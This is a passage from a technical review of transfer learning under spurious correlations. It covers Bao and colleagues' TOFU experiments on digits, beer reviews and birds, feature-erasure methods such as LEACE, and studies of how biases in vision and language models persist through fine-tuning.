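| Even → odd digits | 71.1% | 9.7% | 19.2% | 11.5% | 10.1% |
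| Look → palate | 70.0% | 46.9% | 22.8% | 49.3% | 52.8% |
| Aroma → palate | 68.3% | 46.9% | 14.0% | 47.9% | 50.0% |
| Cancer risk → carriers | 72.7% | 79.3% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 71.1% |
| Carriers → cancer risk | 83.4% | 71.6% | 64.1% | 72.0% | 61.9% |
| Waterfowl → seabirds | 99.5% | 81.8% | 87.8% | 82.0% | 88.0% |
| Seabirds → waterfowl | 93.3% | 75.1% | 94.6% | 78.2% | 93.5% |
| Average of all 12 pairs | | 55.2% | 43.7% | 55.8% | 56.4% |

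On average, fine-tuning and multitask training scored about one point higher than ERM, which did not use the source task, and reuse scored more than eleven points lower than ERM. The method that Bao and colleagues propose averaged 79.3%, and an oracle averaged 79.6%. The gain from multitask training comes from the bird pairs. Over the other ten pairs, multitask training averaged 49.5% and ERM averaged 50.6%.

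The contrast is clearest on the digit tasks. The source models were right about 71% of the time on their own tasks, where an oracle scored about 68%. On the target test images, fine-tuned classifiers scored 11%, close to the 10% that a classifier following only colour would score. Bao and colleagues found a similar result with an easier pair of two-class tasks, where the source task was telling 0 from 1 and the target task was telling 2 from 3. ERM and fine-tuning each scored 11% and reuse scored 41%, so even reuse did worse than always giving the same answer.

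On the beer reviews, with aroma as the source task and palate as the target, reuse scored 14.0%, close to the 10% of a classifier that follows only the artificial word. The new last layer could follow the word only if the frozen source representation encoded it, so the low score is evidence that it did. ERM scored 46.9%, presumably because it could learn words that describe the palate, while reuse was limited to features learned for aroma.

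Adding source tasks did not help reliably. Bao and colleagues built three source tasks, each with two digits and a different pair of colours, and a target task of identifying the digits 6, 7 and 8. Always guessing the same digit would be right about 33% of the time. With all three source tasks, multitask training scored 26%, reuse 34% and fine-tuning 40%. Results varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points for reuse and 26 for fine-tuning.

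### Why the bird tasks came out differently

Reuse beat ERM by 6 points on seabirds and by almost 20 on waterfowl, and multitask training did about as well. Fine-tuning gained 0 points on seabirds and 3 on waterfowl, less than the variation between runs.

Bao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because low-level image patterns such as edges are useful in many tasks, whereas the words that praise a beer's look are of little use for judging its palate. This does not explain the poor results on digits, which are also images. For digits, they conjecture that models trained from scratch are more prone to spurious correlations. Their digit network started from random weights, while the networks for the other data sets used pretrained components.

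There is good evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a bird classifier needs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted only a new last layer to a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, using balanced data from Waterbirds. The network reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group, compared with about 91% for the same kind of network with all its layers trained using group DRO. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the bird types, reached 94%.

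But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because ERM and fine-tuning started from the same pretrained bird network and gained much less. Reuse also did worse than ERM when Bao and colleagues transferred a pretrained image network from detecting eyeglasses to recognising blond hair.

Overlap between the stable features of the two tasks is a better explanation, though Bao and colleagues did not test it directly. Seabirds and waterfowl both differ from landbirds in their bills, feet and bodies, so a representation trained on one task already contains an accurate feature for the other. This is the third case in the two-number example. The stable features for eyeglasses and hair colour do not overlap, and neither do those for look and palate.

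The amount of data may also matter. The waterfowl task had only about 300 training images, and the seabird task nearly 1,200. ERM adjusts the whole network, so with 300 images it can easily memorise the birds on unusual backgrounds, while reuse can adjust only the last layer. This could explain the larger gain on waterfowl, but it is also a conjecture.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise was only partly true in the beer experiments. Source models for palate scored between 57% and 59% on their own task, compared with 74% for an oracle, so they had not fully learned to ignore the artificial word. Some of the failure in transfers from palate may therefore have come from the source model. The digit experiments are a cleaner test because their source models matched the oracle.

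For the second premise, Izmailov and colleagues compared the representations of networks trained with ERM and with group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. Retraining each network's last layer on balanced data changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. Group DRO had therefore mostly learned better last-layer weights, and its representation was no better than ERM's. A linear classifier could also identify the background from an ERM representation with 91.4% accuracy in the worst group. But training sometimes removes part of an unstable feature. On the celebrity faces, gender became harder to recover from many of the networks as they learned to recognise blond hair.

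*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) tests the third premise in a different kind of model, which receives labeled examples in its input and classifies a new one without changing its weights. A model trained to resist a spurious feature in one task also worked on new tasks without spurious features, but failed on new tasks with them. Training on many tasks with varied spurious features fixed this failure for new tasks generated in a similar way.

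*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) also finds that the target data matter most. It fine-tunes language models on two classification tasks, one of them predicting people's occupations from online biographies, and bias in the fine-tuning data accounts for most of the variation in the final models' bias. Removing the correlation from the target data would make the third premise false, although a bias already in the source model can sometimes remain.

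The fourth premise needs a qualification when the stable feature is nearly sufficient. Whitening a frozen representation removes the new last layer's preference for features with large variance. Holstege and colleagues derive the resulting weights for the case where noise coordinates outnumber examples and the two numbers grow in proportion. Under their simulation settings, the formula gives the stable feature an influence of 0.97 on the output and the unstable feature 0.02. Whitening can therefore improve reuse with little extra work, but it does not help when the stable feature is noisy. In the 80% case of the two-number example, the most accurate predictor for the target data follows greenness. Whitening only changes the coordinates, so unpenalised logistic regression would make the same predictions with or without it.

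Another approach changes what training on the target rewards. Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024), in *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, first learn a small set of features that are useful across all source environments. Fine-tuning then carries a penalty on any part of the target predictions that these features cannot express:

target loss + λ₁ × (size of the part outside the shared features)² + λ₂ × (size of the weights)².

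Their theory assumes that the correlation between an environmental feature and the label averages to zero over environments. This would hold if cows were photographed on grass in half the countries and on sand in the other half. If grass appears in 80% of cow pictures in one country and 90% in another, the correlation is positive in both and changes little, so the method would probably keep grass as a shared feature. The penalty also assumes that the target uses the same stable features as the source. When the task changes from look to palate, the penalty would discourage the model from learning the words it needs.

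### Removing the environment with an adversary

The second premise suggests a more direct repair, which is to erase Z from the representation before transfer. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) introduced a well-known method that might seem to do this. It trains three components together: a feature extractor, a label predictor and a domain classifier that guesses which domain each example came from. The objective is

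minimise over features and label predictor, maximise over domain classifier: L_label − λ L_domain,

where L_domain is the domain classifier's loss. The feature extractor thus learns features that predict the label but make the domain hard to guess. The method was designed to adapt a model from a source domain to a target domain, but one can also treat the two source environments as domains.

A feature can be unstable without revealing which environment an example came from. Bao and colleagues give the example of faces split into young and old. If both sets contain the same share of men, gender does not help the domain classifier tell them apart, so the feature extractor is not trained to remove it. Yet gender may predict blond hair differently in the two sets, because many older people have white hair.

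In the earlier two-feature example, where x₁ is stable and x₂ unstable, the method can even keep the wrong feature. Each feature is 1 in half the examples in every environment, so neither alone helps identify the environment. Together they give a little information about it, because they agree in 80% of examples in the first environment and 74% in the second. Dropping either feature removes this information. The label predictor does better with x₂, so the method keeps x₂ and drops x₁.

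Comparing environments separately within each class would detect this case. Among examples with label 1, x₂ is 1 in 100% of cases in the first environment and 90% in the second, while x₁ is 1 in 80% of cases in both. But such a method uses only the source data, and fine-tuning can make the model rely on x₂ again. In Bao and colleagues' test on faces, the best of three methods that match features across environments raised average worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning from ERM's 61.0% to only 66.8%.

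Matching features across environments also forces errors when a label is more common in one environment than in another. Suppose 50% of the animals in one country are cows, and 80% in another. If the representation has the same distribution in both countries, any classifier built on it must predict "cow" equally often in both, so its error rates in the two countries must add up to at least 30%. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general bound of this kind and constructs a case in which an invariant representation with a small source error still fails on the target.

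### Erasing a labelled feature

If someone has labelled Z itself, a method can erase Z directly instead of erasing the environment. Early methods trained a probe, a classifier that predicts Z from the representation, and removed whatever the probe used. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that when Z is correlated with the label, the probe may also use the label's features, even if the features of Z alone would let it predict Z perfectly. Removing what the probe used can then remove the label's features too.

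Suppose a probe for greenness gives a weight of 0.5 to shape and 1 to greenness. Null-space projection, one of the methods Kumar and colleagues study, removes the probe's direction from the representation. The source classifier used shape alone, but on the projected representation its output becomes 0.8 × shape − 0.4 × greenness, so it now depends on the feature that the projection was meant to remove. Repeating the procedure with new probes can eventually destroy all the useful information. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, stronger correlations led to greater damage, until the main classifier did no better than chance. Adversarial removal has a related flaw, since a mixture of the two features can make the adversary fail and still give the main task a larger margin than the clean feature does.

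*LEACE* (2023) replaces the trained probe with a formula. If Φ is the representation, μ its mean and Σ its covariance matrix, the erased representation is

Φ − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (Φ − μ).

For a feature with two values, LEACE whitens the representation, uses P to remove the direction that separates the average representations of pictures with and without the feature, and then undoes the whitening. On the data used to fit LEACE, no linear classifier can then predict the feature better than a constant guess. Among the linear transformations (with a constant shift) that achieve this, LEACE changes the representation least in mean squared distance.

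Correlation with the label still causes difficulties. Say that shape always identifies cows in the source data, and greenness agrees with the cow label 90% of the time. The formula then reduces the two numbers to one, shape − 0.8 × greenness:

| Picture | Share of pictures | Before erasure (shape, greenness) | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 45% | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| Cow on sand | 5% | (1, −1) | 1.8 |
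| Camel on sand | 45% | (−1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Camel on grass | 5% | (−1, 1) | −1.8 |

The new number averages zero on both backgrounds, but among the cows alone, it still identifies exactly which ones stand on grass. Cows on grass and camels on sand, which make up 90% of the pictures, are now only 0.4 apart instead of 2. If the measurement of shape has random noise with standard deviation 0.3, about a quarter of these pictures fall on the wrong side of zero.

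He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. When the label and Z are correlated, any representation that hides Z from linear classifiers both in the data as a whole and within each class also loses its linear information about the label. Their alternative removes only the differences that Z makes within each class. In the cow example, this turns the two numbers into shape and 0.8 × shape. The animals stay as far apart as before, and the background can be predicted only from the kind of animal. For transfer, erasing within classes seems better, because it separates greenness from the cow label before the sheep task begins.

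He and colleagues were concerned with privacy, but their main medical test involves a well-known spurious correlation. A chest tube is a treatment for a collapsed lung, and classifiers often use the tube to detect the condition. In 19,237 chest X-rays, 88% of those with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, the tube could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasure within classes recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost after LEACE, and left about as much information about the tube within each diagnosis as LEACE did.

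Neither version fits the usual transfer problem well. Both need labels for Z, and the within-class version needs them together with the task labels, but source data often has only environment labels. The guarantees also cover only linear classifiers. A new last layer is linear, so erasure may help with reuse, but fine-tuning can recompute the background from the pixels. *LEACE* proposes erasing the feature at every layer in turn. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) finds that the linear method reliably makes features harder to learn, but that the quadratic methods it tested, which remove more than linear information, backfired.

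### When the representation really does lose the background

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) offers the best evidence that reuse can succeed once the second premise is false. It studies CLIP and SigLIP 2, two models trained to match images with text. In these models, the representation of a composite picture is close to the sum of the representations of its object and its background. Zaazou and Thomas paste each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting representations. Averaging preserves the object's contribution, which is the same in every picture, and cancels the differences between backgrounds. They then train the image network to give every composite of an object that object's average representation.

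After this step, they freeze the network and fit a new last layer to Waterbirds with ordinary ERM. Worst-group accuracy exceeds 90% even when every training waterbird appears on water and every landbird on land. The third and fourth premises hold fully in this test, since the background predicts the label perfectly and ERM would reward using it. But the frozen network passes little background information to the new last layer.

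The averages matter as well as the random backgrounds. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the averages with one arbitrary vector for each class, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on a synthetic test but fell to 11.7% on real photographs. The full procedure needs to run only once for a broad category such as vehicles, and about 50 cut-out objects give nearly its best results. But someone must already know that the background is the unstable feature and be able to vary it independently of the object. This is much harder when the unstable feature is a hospital's scanning habits than when it is the lake behind a bird.

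## Biases inherited from the source model

In Bao and colleagues' experiments, the target data linked the unstable feature to the label. Without this link, the sheep and antelope photographs would give no reason to use the background, but the new classifier might still use it, because both fine-tuning and reuse carry over weights from the source model. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) call this bias transfer in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, where a bias is a strong response to a feature that should not affect the prediction.

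There are two ways to clean the target data, and they have very different effects on an inherited bias. A photographer could show every animal against a blank wall, which leaves out the background, or could show sheep and antelopes equally often on grass and on sand.

### Why fine-tuning can leave source weights unchanged

Salman and colleagues explain the problem with a linear classifier. It has weights w and gives label 1 a probability of σ(w·x), where σ is the logistic function. Training on the source data produces the weights w_src, and fine-tuning then takes gradient steps from there on the target examples. For an example with label y, which is 0 or 1, the gradient of the logistic loss is

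(σ(w·x) − y) x.

The part in brackets is a single number, so each step adds a multiple of some target input to the weights. After any number of steps,

w = w_src + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the target inputs and the numbers a₁ to aₙ depend on the training. The change in the weights therefore stays in the span of the target inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Now take a direction v that is perpendicular to every target input, so that v·xᵢ = 0 for each i. The added terms vanish, and

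v·w = v·w_src.

The classifier responds to v exactly as the source model did, however long training lasts. Such directions always exist when there are fewer target examples than input values, which is common with images. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, while the largest target data set Salman and colleagues used has 75,750 training images.

For example, suppose an input has one value for shape (+1 for sheep, −1 for antelopes) and one for a yellow square in the corner (1 if present, 0 if not). The source model gives the square a weight of 3. Fine-tuning might set the weight on shape to 2, but it does not change the weight on the square, because no target photograph contains one. An antelope then scores −2 without the square and +1 with it, so adding a square makes the classifier call it a sheep. Ordinary target test images would not reveal this error, because they contain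 no squares either.

The outcome changes if half the sheep and half the antelopes have a square. The weight of 3 now causes mistakes on antelopes with squares, and gradient steps push it towards zero. In the linear case, then, balanced target data can correct an inherited bias, but data without the feature cannot. (A penalty on large weights would slowly shrink the leftover weight in either case.)

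This argument applies only partly to deep networks. The first layer of a convolutional network processes small patches, not whole images. In ResNet-18, which Salman and colleagues used in most of their experiments, a patch is 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 values, and a single varied photograph can contain enough different patches to span all 147 dimensions. Fine-tuning can therefore change the response to a yellow square even if no target image contains one, although the target loss does not particularly favour such a change.

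### A yellow square on ImageNet dogs

To test whether biases persist in real networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. They trained one source model on the modified dataset and another on the original, then adapted both to various other image tasks whose training data contained no squares. To measure the bias, they added the square to test images that a model had classified correctly and counted how many it then got wrong. The model trained on the original ImageNet serves as a control, since covering part of an image can cause mistakes by itself.

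With reuse, the models transferred from the altered ImageNet were more sensitive to the square on all the target tasks. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the effect but did not remove it. Adding squares to a small fraction of the source images was enough to produce the effect. Adding them to more images made the source model more sensitive, but did not consistently make the target models more sensitive. Testing the source model is therefore a poor way to predict how much of a bias will survive transfer.

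Salman and colleagues then put the square on random target training images from every class. Fine-tuning the whole network on these balanced data removed the bias, as the linear case would suggest. Reusing the frozen representation did not fully remove it, probably because that representation mixes the square with useful features. For example, if one of its numbers equals shape + 3 × square, a new last layer can change the weight on that number but cannot separate its two parts, while full fine-tuning can change how the number is computed.

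The result for full fine-tuning on square-free data also depends on the network. Salman and colleagues repeated the experiment with other standard architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The bias again carried over with reuse, but under full fine-tuning, every other architecture they tried was more resistant to it than ResNet-18.

### People, faces and tennis balls

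Yellow squares on dogs are artificial, so Salman and colleagues also tested more natural features. In one experiment, they trained a source model on photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, choosing pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. They then adapted the model to 485 new pictures of each animal, none with people. The presence of a person still strongly affected the adapted model's predictions, under both reuse and full fine-tuning.

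In another experiment, the task was to tell young faces from old ones. In the source data, 80% of the young faces belonged to women and 80% of the old faces to men. One target set contained only women, half of them young, and another contained 2,500 faces for each combination of age and gender. On both sets, models adapted from this source data were more sensitive to gender than models adapted from balanced source data. The difference remained even when Salman and colleagues trained every layer on the balanced target set, which had removed the sensitivity to the yellow square.

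The researchers also looked for biases that ImageNet already contains. A standard ImageNet model tends to predict "tennis ball" when a picture has a yellow circle on it, and "chainlink fence" when it has a chain-like pattern. CIFAR-10 has neither class, but when they added these patterns to CIFAR-10 test images, the predictions of models adapted from ImageNet shifted heavily towards certain classes, while those of models trained from scratch stayed spread almost evenly. The fence pattern had a similar effect on models adapted to birds, flowers, food and scenes.

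*Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (Ranjit, Wang and colleagues, 2023) credits Salman and colleagues with the first evidence of bias transfer from both synthetic and real data. The ImageNet patterns are the most worrying part of this evidence in practice, because someone sorting pictures of aeroplanes and frogs is unlikely to think of adding tennis balls to balance them.

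### Correcting the bias with fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, are more optimistic. They trained one source model to recognise gender from celebrity faces, and three control models to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each model on 1,024 images for each of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of people without an attribute whom the classifier labels as having it.

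The gender model led to no more bias than the controls for seven of the 11 attributes, but it led to more for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags). An inherited bias was more likely to matter when the target data linked the attribute strongly to gender and when the attribute was harder to recognise than gender. More fine-tuning data closed the gap between the gender model and the control, at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags.

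Wang and Russakovsky then tried to correct the bias through the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in both the fine-tuning and test data. They raised this share in the fine-tuning data by replacing images or giving more weight to some existing ones. The table shows results for a network pretrained without labels. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the classifier ranks a random person with eye bags above a random person without them.

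| Women's share of eye bags in fine-tuning data | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A moderate change to the fine-tuning data removed most of the gap and only slightly reduced accuracy. It did not require a new source model, which would have been far more expensive. But the original fine-tuning data also linked eye bags to men, so part of the gap came from the target data. These experiments therefore show that better target data can reduce the total bias, but they don't measure how much of the inherited bias remains.

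The same approach helped with objects that were rare in the source data. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two models on 128 images to recognise household objects from around the world. The model pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4%, and the one pretrained on a more geographically diverse collection scored 13.1%. Increasing the share of geographically diverse images in the fine-tuning data from 10% to 20% raised the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%.

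### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky attribute the disagreement mainly to frozen layers. This fits the balanced yellow-square experiment, where some of the bias remained with frozen layers but not after full fine-tuning. It does not explain the other results, because the effects of people, gender and the ImageNet patterns all persisted after full fine-tuning.

| Inherited bias | Feature in the target data | Reuse | Full fine-tuning |
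|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Absent | Persists | Persists, but is weaker |
| Yellow square | Balanced | Partly persists | Disappears |
| People with dogs | Absent | Persists | Persists |
| Gender and age | Women only | Persists | Persists |
| Gender and age | Balanced | Persists | Persists |
| Tennis ball, fence | Classes absent | Persists | Persists |
| Gender, 11 face attributes | Both genders present | Not tested | Persists for 4 of 11 with 1,024 images |

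Whether the target data contain the feature explains most of the difference. Wang and Russakovsky's face data always included both men and women, so training could correct the model's response to gender. The pictures of cats and dogs contained no people, and CIFAR-10 has no classes for tennis balls or fences.

The papers' real conflict is over the balanced faces, and the choice of task probably explains much of it. Wang and Russakovsky left out age because youth looks different in men and women. Salman and colleagues used age in both the source and the target task, so their source model had already combined signs of age with signs of gender and could do fairly well on the target task without separating them. Their target set had 10,000 faces, more than Wang and Russakovsky needed for eye bags, so too little data is a less likely cause. The papers also set different standards. Salman and colleagues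 counted any bias beyond that of a model trained on balanced source data as bias transfer, while Wang and Russakovsky mostly asked whether the gap could be made small.

No experiment has varied all these conditions together. Fine-tuning on balanced data does not reliably correct inherited bias. *SWiFT* (2025), which includes tests on chest X-rays, finds that fine-tuning a whole network on balanced data improves fairness inconsistently and sometimes makes the model less fair.

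Ranjit and colleagues provide some further evidence on the effect of the amount of target data. They measured how similar a network's representations of men and women were to its representations of objects such as cars, then compared the rankings of these similarities before and after fine-tuning. For CLIP, the rank correlation was 0.87 after fine-tuning on COCO and 0.65 on the larger Open Images. Five of the six networks had a lower correlation on Open Images, although the images used for the measurement also differed. ResNet-18 had the lowest correlation on COCO, at 0.07, but its predictions kept the planted bias most strongly in Salman and colleagues' tests. Changes in a representation's similarities are evidently not a reliable measure of changes in what the classifier uses.

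### Position and annotations in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and add information about where each patch was. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) estimate how much a model's output depends on this information. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so position is a useful clue in ImageNet, and the pretrained model they tested relied on it to some extent. Position doesn't help with satellite images, where a river or road can be anywhere, but it is essential for a set of house numbers where the task is to read only the middle digit.

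Fine-tuned models generally relied on position slightly less than models trained from scratch. If pretraining fixed a model's use of position, the difference should instead have been toward the reliance learned from ImageNet. Bruintjes and van Gemert trained each model only once, so the small difference could be chance, but the results show no sign of a strong inherited bias. The linear argument leads us to expect this, because every target image contains information about position and training can adjust the model's response to it.

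A study of chest X-rays seems to show much stronger persistence. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, whose attention heads compute how much weight to give each patch of the image. On 123 of 200 X-rays, one head in the eighth of the 12 layers gave the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, more than twice as much attention as the centre. When the researchers replaced the text with realistic tissue texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on the affected images and stayed about the same on the others.

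They then fine-tuned the model on the 200 X-rays. The head still favoured the corner in 122 of the 123 images (99.2%) after they trained only the last two layers, and in 121 (98.4%) after they trained all 12. The first result was nearly guaranteed, because the head is below the two trained layers and training them cannot affect its attention. The second is more informative, but the head had little opportunity to change with only 200 images and a low learning rate, which was lower still for earlier layers.

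Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that the printed text was also correlated with disease in the target training images, so the bias may persist partly because of the target data.

It is also unclear whether the head affects any diagnosis. In a classifier already fine-tuned for chest X-rays, switching the head off changed 4.9% of predictions on the affected images and 5.2% on the rest. Switching off three suspicious heads changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network encode the same text, but the results are equally consistent with a classifier that does not use the text. They also erased the text but measured only attention; checking whether the diagnoses changed would be a more direct test.

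One remedy they propose is to train on X-rays without text annotations. The model then would not learn from the target data to use the text, but the linear argument suggests that this training might not remove a response to text that the model already has. Adding text at random, regardless of the diagnosis, might work better.

### Does pretraining bias predict a language model's later bias?

Most research on bias transfer has concerned language, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). It usually deals with social stereotypes, which can be stable, but the question of what survives adaptation is the same. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They found that reducing bias in the pretrained model may not help after fine-tuning, and that choosing the fine-tuning data carefully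 is more promising.

Other early studies reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they measured bias in different ways before and after adaptation. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) used the same measure both times. Their models had to work out which of two people, such as a carpenter or a nurse, a pronoun referred to. The researchers recorded how much more often a model chose each of 40 occupations when the pronoun was male than when it was female, and compared these numbers before and after adaptation.

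Across the four models tested, the correlation was at least 0.94 when the task was posed as a multiple-choice prompt, with or without solved examples. In comparisons of each base model with its instruction-tuned version, it was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. On a different task, correlations under prompting were also high for age (at least 0.98) but could be much lower for nationality (0.42).

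A prompt leaves every weight unchanged, which makes the prompting result less surprising and the comparison with instruction-tuned models a better test of transfer. A high correlation shows that the pattern of bias across occupations survives, but not that the bias stays the same size. The correlation would still be 1 if adaptation halved every occupation's bias. In Llama 3 70B, prompting without examples reduced the average bias from 22% to 10% while the correlation stayed high. Instruction tuning reduced Mistral's average bias from 41% to 34%.

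A correlation also cannot show that pretraining caused the later bias. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this by fine-tuning two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, with three random seeds. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two shared data sets.

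Measuring a bias before fine-tuning would not always have predicted the bias afterward. Itzhak and colleagues list scores for three biases in the pretrained versions of OLMo and T5, and five of the six scores are statistically indistinguishable from zero. After the original fine-tuning, all six differ clearly from zero, and two of the three biases have opposite signs in the two models. Pretraining may therefore create a tendency that appears only after fine-tuning, so finding no bias in the source model does not rule out an inherited one.

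The fine-tuning data can also influence a model's biases more than the pretrained model does. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tunes models to judge whether Bengali texts are positive or negative. With some of the data sets, the final model always favours the same group, such as Bangladeshis or Indians, whichever pretrained model it started from. A plausible explanation is that these data contain a good deal about the groups, while general instruction data contain little that would correct a model's response to the wording of survival rates.

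Inherited biases might also be harder to remove. Steed and colleagues found that simple changes to how often terms occur together in the fine-tuning data had no effect on pretrained models. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied a harmless kind of bias, the tendency to give the same answer when many answers are acceptable. One version of Olmo 3 always returned "Monarch" when asked for a random popular butterfly. They called a bias deep if the answer stayed the same when they put the question in other everyday situations, and shallow otherwise.

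After pretraining, deep biases appeared on 9.8% of 4,442 questions and shallow ones on 8.0%. By the end of all later training, those shares had risen to 12.6% and 38.9%. The deeper a bias was after the first stage of fine-tuning, the more often its answer matched the pretrained model's top answer, from 21% of cases for the shallowest biases to 62% for the deepest. This supports the view that many persistent biases come from pretraining.

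Vo and colleagues also conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, but their evidence for this is weaker. Further fine-tuning on varied answers reduced deep biases from 10.8% of questions to 6.3%, and shallow ones from 25.0% to 14.7%. Shallow biases fell by more percentage points (10.3, compared with 4.5 for deep ones), but they were more common to begin with, and the proportional reductions were almost the same, at 42% for deep biases and 41% for shallow ones. A system prompt optimised for variety did remove a larger share of the shallow biases, 23% compared with 15% of the deep ones.

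## Transferring knowledge of the unstable features

A source model's weights can transfer reliance on an unstable feature to the target task, but not the information that the feature is unstable. Bao and colleagues' method, TOFU (transfer of unstable features), transfers this information directly. It learns a representation of the unstable features from the source task, uses that representation to group the target examples, and trains a new target classifier on these groups with group DRO.

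In the animal example, the method uses cow and camel photographs from two countries to train a network that tells grass from sand. The network then sorts the sheep and antelope photographs by background, and the new classifier has to recognize sheep well on both sand and grass. Nobody has to label the backgrounds or know that they are the problem.

### Learning the unstable features from the source task

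The source stage begins like Predict then Interpolate. A classifier fᵢ trained on environment i splits the examples of every other environment j into those it classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. TOFU then trains a network f_Z that places two examples with the same label close together if fᵢ classified both correctly, and far apart if it classified only one correctly.

If grass is a stronger clue to cows in country i than in country j, the cows that fᵢ gets wrong in country j are mostly cows on sand. Predict then Interpolate uses the split between correct and incorrect predictions to train a better cow classifier, while TOFU uses it to learn what distinguishes pictures of cows on grass from pictures of cows on sand.

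To train f_Z, take two batches of correctly classified examples, X₁ and X₂, and one batch of mistakes, X₃, all with the same label and from the same environment. Write m(X) for the average of f_Z over a batch. The network minimises the triplet loss

L = max(0, δ + ‖m(X₁) − m(X₂)‖² − ‖m(X₁) − m(X₃)‖²),

summed over all labels and all ordered pairs of environments. The loss is zero once the squared distance to the mistakes exceeds the squared distance between the two correct batches by at least δ, which Bao and colleagues set to 0.3.

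Correct predictions and mistakes have to be compared within one label. Across both labels, the correct predictions are mostly cows on grass and camels on sand, while the mistakes are mostly cows on sand and camels on grass. Both groups contain both backgrounds, so you can't learn much about the background by comparing them as wholes. A network trained that way would learn whether the background is usual for the animal, which is of no use for sheep. Among cows alone, the correct predictions are mostly on grass and the mistakes are mostly on sand.

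Bao and colleagues tested a version of TOFU that compared examples regardless of label. Accuracy fell from 69.1% to 19.2% on one digit transfer and from 66.8% to 18.7% on the other. On the six beer-review transfers, average accuracy fell from 77.0% to 64.0%, still above the 55.8% from fine-tuning.

### Using them in the target task

The target stage first applies f_Z to the target examples and clusters the examples of each label separately with k-means, which puts each example in the cluster with the nearest centre. It then trains the target classifier to minimise the loss on the cluster where the loss is highest.

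The target examples need to be clustered within each label, because clustering them all together would not expose a classifier that relies on the background. Suppose sheep and antelopes are equally common, 90% of the sheep stand on grass, and 90% of the antelopes stand on sand. Clustering all the examples by background would give a grass cluster that is 90% sheep and a sand cluster that is 90% antelopes. A classifier that relies on the background is right 90% of the time in both, so group DRO would barely penalize it. Clustering within each label gives four groups, and the same classifier is wrong on every example in two of them, the sheep on sand and the antelopes on grass.

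In their main experiments, Bao and colleagues used two clusters per label, even for digits that came in five colours. Two can be enough because the important distinction is between a digit's usual colour and all the others. On the medical abstracts, using up to five clusters made the results less variable but not much better.

TOFU also uses the clusters for model selection. It sorts the validation examples in the same way and picks the model that does best on its worst cluster, so model selection requires no group labels.

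### What the theorem covers

Bao and colleagues prove that the split carries information about the unstable feature Z. Take examples from environment j with the same label, and write Z(X) for the average of Z over a batch. For large enough batches,

‖Z(X₁) − Z(X₂)‖ < ‖Z(X₁) − Z(X₃)‖

almost surely. The two correct batches come from the same distribution, so their averages converge and the left side tends to zero. The right side tends to the difference between the average of Z among correct predictions and among mistakes, so the proof only has to show that this difference is not zero.

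The proof covers tasks with two labels and makes these assumptions:

- The stable feature C and the unstable feature Z are independent given the label.
- Both labels, and all values of Z, are equally common in each part of the split, and Z has the same overall frequencies in the two environments.
- The classifier fᵢ has learned the true probability of the label given C and Z in environment i, and each prediction is a random draw from that probability.
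- Z is positively correlated with the label in both environments, and more strongly in environment i, where fᵢ was trained.

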